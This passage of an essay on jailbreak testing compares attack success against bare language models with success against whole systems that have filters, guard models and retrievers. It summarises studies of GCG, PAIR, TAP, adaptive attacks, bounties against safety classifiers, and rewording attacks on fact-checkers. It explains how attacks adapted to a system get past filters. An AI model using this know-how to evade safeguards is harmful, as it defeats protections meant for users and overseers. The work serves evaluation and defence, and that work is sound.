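Much of that gap is probably due to chance in the search. The lower estimate counts a request as blocked if any of six separate searches failed on it. Two searches that each succeed on 74% of requests against the bare model, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%, even with no safeguard present. The separate attacks gave a similar figure for three of the four real pairs in the experiment. Multiplying or intersecting results from separate attacks therefore tends to overestimate the system's safety, whether or not its stages interact.

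### An upper bound, and rankings that can reverse

A filter that only blocks can't write a harmful answer. For a fixed set of attack prompts, the model's own failure rate is therefore an upper bound on the system's, provided that the model has the same instructions and settings in both tests. If the model alone complies with 2% of the prompts, the system will comply with at most 2%, but if the model complies with 90%, the system's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

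The bound applies only to those prompts. An attacker who searches again with the filter in place may find better ones and exceed the rate that a weaker search reached on the bare model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard and on 75% with a system prompt that encouraged refusals. The rate was probably higher with the system prompt because the second search ran for longer and started from prompts that had already worked on the bare model.

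The bound also covers only how often the system fails, not how much harm each failure does. Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak that produces forbidden text in a plain chatbot can, in an agent with tools, become a command to read files or send messages.

Even if the prompts stay the same, adding a filter can change which attack works best. Suppose a gibberish attack succeeds on 90% of requests to a bare model and a readable attack succeeds on 40%. A filter passes 5% of the gibberish prompts and 80% of the readable ones. With the filter in place, the gibberish attack succeeds at most 5% of the time. The readable attack succeeds at least 20% of the time, even if every prompt the filter blocks would have worked on the bare model. The readable attack is therefore more successful against the filtered system, regardless of which prompts the filter blocks.

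Alotaibi and Ahmed measured such a reversal. On bare Vicuna-7B, adding a ready-made universal suffix raised the success rate from 7% for the plain request to 32%. Behind a filter that measures perplexity in short windows, the plain request still succeeded 7% of the time, but the version with the suffix never succeeded. In the AutoDAN experiment described earlier, GCG's success rate similarly fell from slightly above that of the competing attack to zero. Ranking attacks by their success on a bare model is therefore a poor guide to which one most threatens a particular product.

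### Stages that change what the model reads

The upper bound disappears when an earlier stage changes the model's input. Take a fact-checker with a retriever and a judging model. Given the right evidence, the judging model errs on 5% of claims. Without it, the model is reduced to guessing and errs on 50%. The retriever finds the right evidence 70% of the time, so the system's error rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 3.5% + 15% = 18.5%

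That is more than three times the model's error rate in a test that supplies the right evidence. Most of the system's errors come from the 30% of claims with missing evidence, and such a test never includes those claims.

Now suppose an attacker rewords the claims without changing their meaning. The table keeps the error rate without evidence at 50%.

| Effect of the rewording | Right evidence found | Model's error rate with it | System's error rate |
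|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Confuses the model | 70% | 15% | 25.5% |
| Misleads the retriever | 40% | 5% | 32% |
| Confuses the model but helps the retriever | 90% | 15% | 18.5% |

In a test of the model alone, the rewording in the third row would have a success rate of zero, although it does the most damage to the system. The rewording in the fourth row would look like a strong attack because it triples the model's errors, yet the system's error rate doesn't change. This could happen if the new wording added a name or a date that made the evidence easier to find.

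The 18.5% figure assumes that the tester measured the model without evidence on the claims the retriever missed, and with evidence on the rest. Suppose the tester instead ran every claim through the model twice, once with the right evidence and once without, and got error rates of 5% and 50%. The system's error rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 35%, depending on which claims the retriever missed. At 35%, the model is wrong on all the claims the retriever missed, which are 30% of the total, and on another 5% for which it had evidence. A retriever probably fails most often on obscure claims, which the model is also less likely to know about, so I expect the true figure to be above 18.5%.

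Retrievers can fail when a claim is reworded. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* includes ClaimBuster, an older fact-checker that finds evidence by matching words. For reworded claims, ClaimBuster often returned a result of insufficient information. The paper counts this result as an error, which is reasonable for a user who needs a verdict, but it is less serious than calling a false claim true.

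Chatbots can have the same problem. Two of the seven safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test changed the model's input. One was the system prompt that encouraged refusals, and the other ran the model on several copies of the prompt with some characters swapped and took a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent 100 harmless prompts to each safeguard separately, and at least one safeguard refused 60 of them. If the safeguards could only block prompts, the full system would have refused the same 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone.

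### What changes for the attacker

Attacking a whole system also requires a different kind of search. GCG relies on gradients, which estimate how the loss changes as each token changes. An attacker with the weights of every filter could add the filters' scores to the loss, much as Jain and colleagues did with perplexity. But a search engine's document selection is discrete, and an output filter scores finished text that the model generated one token at a time, so neither provides a gradient from the final decision back to the prompt.

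The attacker usually gets less feedback too. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting* assumes that someone attacking a fact-checker sees only a verdict of true or false. Suppose one rewording lowers the model's confidence in the right verdict from 95% to 55%, and another has no effect. A search with access to the scores would keep the first and build on it, but an attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell them apart. The attacker also can't tell whether the retriever or the model stopped the attack, so they don't know what to change next. The same problem can arise with a chatbot if its filters and model all return the same refusal.

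Query limits make a slow search impractical. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting* allows ten queries per claim, too few for even one round of GCG. Failed attempts also stay in the account's history. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reviewing this history is a far easier way to spot misuse than judging each query as it arrives, because the account may have made hundreds of queries. This works only if the attacker has to use a hosted service, and they say that developers have published little evidence of how well it works.

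Finally, an attack on a fact-checker has to keep the claim's meaning, and GCG and BEAST have no such constraint. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting* left GCG, BEAST and PromptAttack out of its comparison on the grounds that they jailbreak single models, need thousands of steps and ignore meaning. This is fair to GCG and BEAST but not to PromptAttack, which attacks classifiers, makes at most 19 calls and has a filter for meaning, though a weak one. PromptAttack would have been a useful baseline. If a separate model wrote its nine rewrites, it would need only ten queries to the fact-checker, one for the original claim and one for each rewrite.

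These obstacles make attacks harder to carry out, but an attack that fails because of them is weak evidence that the system is robust.

### Whether filters make a real difference

In the original GCG paper, Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen prompts before they reached the model, while the API did not. The same model was therefore part of two different systems, and an attack could fail on one and work on the other. But they expected such screening to help little in the long run. They wrote that detectors had "universally failed" to protect image classifiers, and that attacking a detector and a model together was an "equally easy" task.

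They offered no experiment on text to support this. Their evidence was a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. An attacker can adjust an image in tiny steps until it fools both the classifier and the detector, but text can't be adjusted this way. Perplexity filters held up better against GCG than the image detectors had against Carlini and Wagner's attacks, although readable attacks soon got past the filters.

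A system is not always as easy to attack as the model alone. If a filter only blocks, every prompt that beats the system also beats the model, so the system can't be easier for an attacker with the same access. The two are equally hard to attack only if plenty of the prompts that work on the model also pass the filter. This is roughly true of readable prompts and a perplexity filter. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, it was not true of the guard model, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that checks both prompts and replies. The guard cut the success rate of the genetic search from 74% to 3%, even though the search took it into account. A different attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against the guarded system 19% of the time. The guard made a large difference, but a tester who tried only the genetic search would have greatly overestimated it.

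Zou and colleagues warned more broadly that a detector that stops today's attacks may not stop one designed to evade it, and that warning has held up well. Nasr and colleagues later broke most of the 12 defences they tested, including filters. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* adds a structural reason for doubt. Filters have to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model behind them can reason at length, so the model may understand a request that the filter can't. This suggests that some attacks will always get through, but it doesn't show how many.

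For models with downloadable weights, the objection is correct. Anyone can run such a model without its developer's filters, and the model is then the whole system. A white-box GCG result describes that situation, apart from any difference in settings. The composition argument applies only where the attacker has to go through the other stages.

Testing a model alone is useful even when it will sit behind filters, because such tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and they show what would happen if a filter failed or someone switched it off. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in favour of either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that some content is harmful whatever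 anyone does with it, and that training models to refuse requests for it is important.

A GCG success rate of 90% is a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals alone, but it is not an estimate of how often a product built on that model would fail. A developer who tests both the model and the product can see how much of the protection comes from the product's filters.

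## 2025 and 2026: what tests of whole systems have found

Researchers have tested several complete systems, including chat models with their filters switched on and fact-checkers that search for evidence. Published jailbreaks usually did much worse once a model had a good filter. Attacks adapted to the system did better, sometimes much better.

### Ten jailbreaks and six filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published jailbreaks on seven models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o, using 417 harmful requests. They then ran six filters separately on the attack prompts, and five of them on the models' replies as well. The filters included OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard (a Meta model trained to classify unsafe text), InjecGuard (a small detector of malicious prompts) and o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model that they prompted to judge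 whether the text was harmful).

The table shows four of the attacks on Mistral-7B, which is easy to jailbreak. The second column gives the success rate against the model alone, as judged by GPT-4. The other columns give the share of attacks in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Passed OpenAI's filter | Passed Llama Guard | Passed InjecGuard | Passed o3 |
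|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | 98% | 37% | 13% | 57% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% | 53% | 0% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | 98% | 28% | 8% | 55% | 1% |
| Random search | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues used the random search attack to break R2D2. It had the highest success rate of the four attacks on the bare model but never got past any of these filters, so filtering again reversed the ranking.

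These pass rates measure only how often an attack got past the filter. Xin and colleagues don't report in their main tables how often an attack both passed the filter and drew a harmful reply. The bounds from the previous section sometimes narrow this down to a small range. TAP succeeded on 98% of requests and passed OpenAI's filter on 28%, so it must have done both on between 26% and 28%. But another attack succeeded on 42% and passed on 64%, so its success rate against the filtered model could be anywhere from 6% to 42%.

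### How many harmless requests the filters blocked

Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. OpenAI's filter blocked 5% of the harmless requests, Llama Guard and InjecGuard 6%, GradSafe (which analyses a model's gradients) 12%, and o3 14%. These requests are hard to classify. For example, one blocked request asked for a poem about the Holocaust, and its harmful counterpart asked for a poem glorifying it. Most users rarely send requests this similar to harmful ones, so the filters would probably block a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

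The sixth filter, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught nearly every attack, but it also blocked all 417 harmless requests, so its detection rate does not show that it can tell the two apart. The paper's main finding is that at least one filter can detect almost every jailbreak. Prompt Guard alone would make that true, but results from o3 also support it, since o3 let through less than 10% of the prompts from each attack. However, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

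Prompt Guard's poor result probably comes from its settings. Xin and colleagues added together its separate scores for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Almost any request to a chatbot is an instruction, so the second score may be high for harmless messages. In their study, the filter caught at least 94% of TAP's prompts on every model, but in another study with different settings, it let 94% of them through.

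None of the ten attacks adapted to the filters, so the low pass rates are weak evidence of how well the filters would stop an attacker who knows about them. Xin and colleagues didn't run GCG, BEAST or PromptAttack.

### GCG against a guarded model

The other study of Prompt Guard, by Wang, Ji and colleagues, did include GCG, run at full strength on 100 requests to Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They then put 13 guardrails in front of or behind the model and sent the same GCG prompts again. The table shows some of the guardrails that read only the prompt.

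| Guardrail | GCG prompts that passed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| GradSafe | 77% | 13% |
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard stopped 61 of the 100 prompts but only three of the 13 that worked against the model, so ten attacks succeeded. If its mistakes had been independent of the model's, about five would have. It mostly blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway, perhaps because both easily recognise the most blatant requests. The numbers are small, but they show that multiplying the two failure rates can make a system look about twice as safe as it is.

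The perplexity filter also did far worse than in the 2023 tests by Jain and colleagues, where it let through at most 1% of GCG's prompts. In both studies, the filter's threshold depended on the most improbable request in a set of harmful requests, but the two teams used different sets. This probably explains much of the difference.

SmoothLLM, a guardrail that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, raised the success rate of a fixed set of 600 multi-message attacks from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang, Ji and colleagues don't explain the increase, which may come from how their program handled long conversations, but a tester who assumed that guardrails can only help would have missed it.

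They also ran an attack that adapts as the conversation goes on, starting afresh against each guarded system. It succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 guardrails. GuardReasoner, the best guardrail on average, cut the mean success rate over nine attacks from 23.7% to 13.5%, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 92% of the time. The mean therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the most effective attack.

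The guardrails blocked up to 8.3% of everyday requests and up to 22.1% of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. WildGuard blocked over 10% of the harmful-looking requests when it checked only the prompt, and under 5% when it also checked the reply, with a similar average success rate for attackers. However, checking the reply means the user has to wait for the model to finish before the check begins.

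In this study, GCG's suffixes came from a search against the bare model. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) lists GCG as inapplicable to models with a separate detector. In its tests on Qwen2.5-7B, every applicable attack succeeded less often with the detector than without it.

Attacks designed for a filtered system can succeed far more often than existing ones. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 0% for existing attacks on one such system and 71% for an attack designed for it.

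### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters around its commercial models that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood human testers' attempts to bypass it but refused too many harmless requests. VentureBeat reported that nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours on the test over two months, for a reward of $15,000, and that nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

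An updated version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic later said that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that works across many questions, not necessarily a fixed string.

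*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this generation with three newer designs. Paid testers tried to find one strategy that would get a system to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Language models wrote the marking criteria and scored the answers.

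| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

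In the final version, a calculation on the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange. The system sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. In tests on stored jailbreaks, this combination beat a pair of separate classifiers, and its two scores were less correlated. That fits the evidence that a different kind of check adds more than a second similar one, although the researchers chose the weights for each pairing on the same data they used to test it.

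The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because one vulnerability is too few to give a precise rate. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounty rules and the questions changed partway through.

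No tester found a strategy that got the final version to answer all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The paid testers also found no such strategy for the two-classifier version but, according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result is therefore good evidence of what those testers could do, but weaker evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

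The refusal rates come from real use, which is a much better test than small sets of prompts. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of the classifiers alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged one query in 2,000 (0.05%). Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless queries affected should be even lower. The paper compares the 0.05% rate with the 0.38% reported for the earlier system. However, its own table gives the previous generation a rate of 0.073% on real traffic, which makes the improvement about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

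Anthropic's figure covers one narrow subject that few users ask about, whereas Xin and colleagues tested filters for ten kinds of harm, using prompts chosen to be difficult. The difference between the results therefore does not show that these classifiers are 100 times more precise.

### Four fact-checking systems

The tests described so far involve jailbreaks. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, by Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), tests fact-checkers under the limits described earlier. The attacker sees only the verdicts, has ten queries per claim and cannot change the claim's meaning. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first model's instructions after each failure.

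Bethany and colleagues gave 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact to each of four quite different target systems. Verifact and ICL are research systems that search Google and pass the results to a language model. Perplexity is a commercial service with live web search, unrelated to the measure of the same name. ClaimBuster is the older word-matching system.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others, assuming that someone attacks every claim and that claims the system already got wrong stay wrong.

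| System | Accuracy before attack | Best word-level attack | New attack | New attack, with defence | Accuracy under new attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 19.95% | 10.43% | 69% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 30.35% | 10.57% | 50% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 97.02% | 58.28% | 2% |

The attack success rates appear to cover only the claims that each system judged correctly at first. For example, one word-level attack scored 0.23% on Perplexity, which matches one success in 431 claims (86.2% of 500), whereas 0.23% of 500 isn't a whole number. This matters when comparing systems. The success rate is ten points higher against Verifact than against ICL, but the two are equally accurate under attack because ICL made more mistakes to begin with.

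About 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would roughly match Perplexity's starting accuracy and beat that of the other three.

The attack cost 30 to 50 cents and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim. Bethany and colleagues had people rate 200 other pairs of claims to set the thresholds for their similarity checks, but nobody rated the successful rewrites. When people reviewed the output of older attacks for AdvGLUE, they rejected at least half of it. Bethany and colleagues used stricter checks than those attacks did, so people should reject a smaller share of their rewrites, but the true success rates are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests. The figures also come from a single run.

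### Whether the comparison is fair

The gap between 3.90% and 40.34% is weaker evidence than it looks that rewriting whole sentences beats changing single words, because most of the comparison was uneven. The new attack tried its rewrites on the real target. The four word-level attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, need scores that the fact-checkers don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate, a RoBERTa model that they had trained on similar political claims, and relied on the attacks transferring to the real target.

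They also limited every method to ten queries, far fewer than TextFooler normally needs. That limit is realistic for a commercial service but not for a surrogate that the attacker runs on their own computer and can query for free.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. To separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of access, they point to a simpler version of their attack that never revises its instructions, which still succeeded 14.55% to 35.92% of the time on the three modern systems. But this version could also try up to ten rewrites on the real target and stop when one worked, so it had the same access advantage as the full attack. A fairer test would send ten word-level edits of each claim straight to the target. Their survey of earlier work lists several word-level attacks that need only a final label, but they tested none of them.

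Since the paper also left out GCG, BEAST and PromptAttack, the 3.90% is not a result for any of them.

The simpler version does show separately how much learning from failed attempts helps. Revising the instructions raised the success rate by about ten percentage points on ICL, five on Perplexity, four on Verifact and two on ClaimBuster, where nearly every rewrite already worked.

### Which designs were weaker

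Bethany and colleagues associate a system's weakness with how it finds evidence, how closely it ties the search to the judgement, and how accurate it was before the attack. ClaimBuster, which matches words, was by far the weakest, and Perplexity, which combines live search and judgement in one service, was the strongest.

The evidence on word matching is convincing, since a reworded claim naturally shares fewer words with the stored evidence. The other conclusions are harder to accept because they come from comparing four systems that differ in many ways at once. Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool, so a more accurate system isn't always harder to fool. The search method can't explain that difference, as both use Google. Their language models also differ, and the researchers had replaced Verifact's usual model with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

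Bethany and colleagues say that their links between rewrites and particular stages are only correlations. A researcher could test these links fairly easily by keeping the judging model and swapping the search method, or by recording whether the search still returned the right evidence after each rewrite.

The defence uses GPT-4o to restate each claim in plain language before the fact-checker sees it. It cut the attack's success rate by 65.18% on ICL (from 30.35% to 10.57%) and by 40% to 49% on the others. These reductions are probably too optimistic, because the test seems to have reused rewrites the attack had already found, without letting it search again. The paper also doesn't report how the defence affects ordinary claims, whose meaning can change when they are simplified. If "nearly doubled" becomes "doubled", a true claim may become false, and the fact-checker would then correctly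 reject the restated claim even though the original was true.

### What a system test should report

Each of these studies leaves out information readers need. A sound report would give six things, with raw counts as well as percentages.

- The stages: every filter, retriever and model, with its version and threshold, and the success rate with the protective stages on and off.
- The access: whether the attacker saw scores, replies or only a verdict, and whether anyone designed the attack for this system.
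- The budget: the number of queries to the full system for each request, plus any computing and human time spent elsewhere.
- The constraint: for a fact-checker or classifier, how the testers checked that the meaning stayed the same, and how many successful rewrites people read.
- The judge: who or what decided that an attack had worked, how often that judge is wrong, and which cases the percentage leaves out.
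- The false-refusal rate: how many harmless messages the system blocked, both in ordinary traffic and among requests on sensitive topics.

With both of the bakery chatbot's filters on, an attack designed for the system obtained a usable quince tart recipe for 9 of 200 requests, compared with 120 of 200 with the filters off. The attacker could write anything, saw only the chatbot's replies and sent at most 20 messages per request. Two people read every reply that the automatic judge had marked as a success. The filters also blocked 3 of 5,000 ordinary customer messages and 11 of 100 innocent questions about quinces. An appendix lists the filters' versions and settings.
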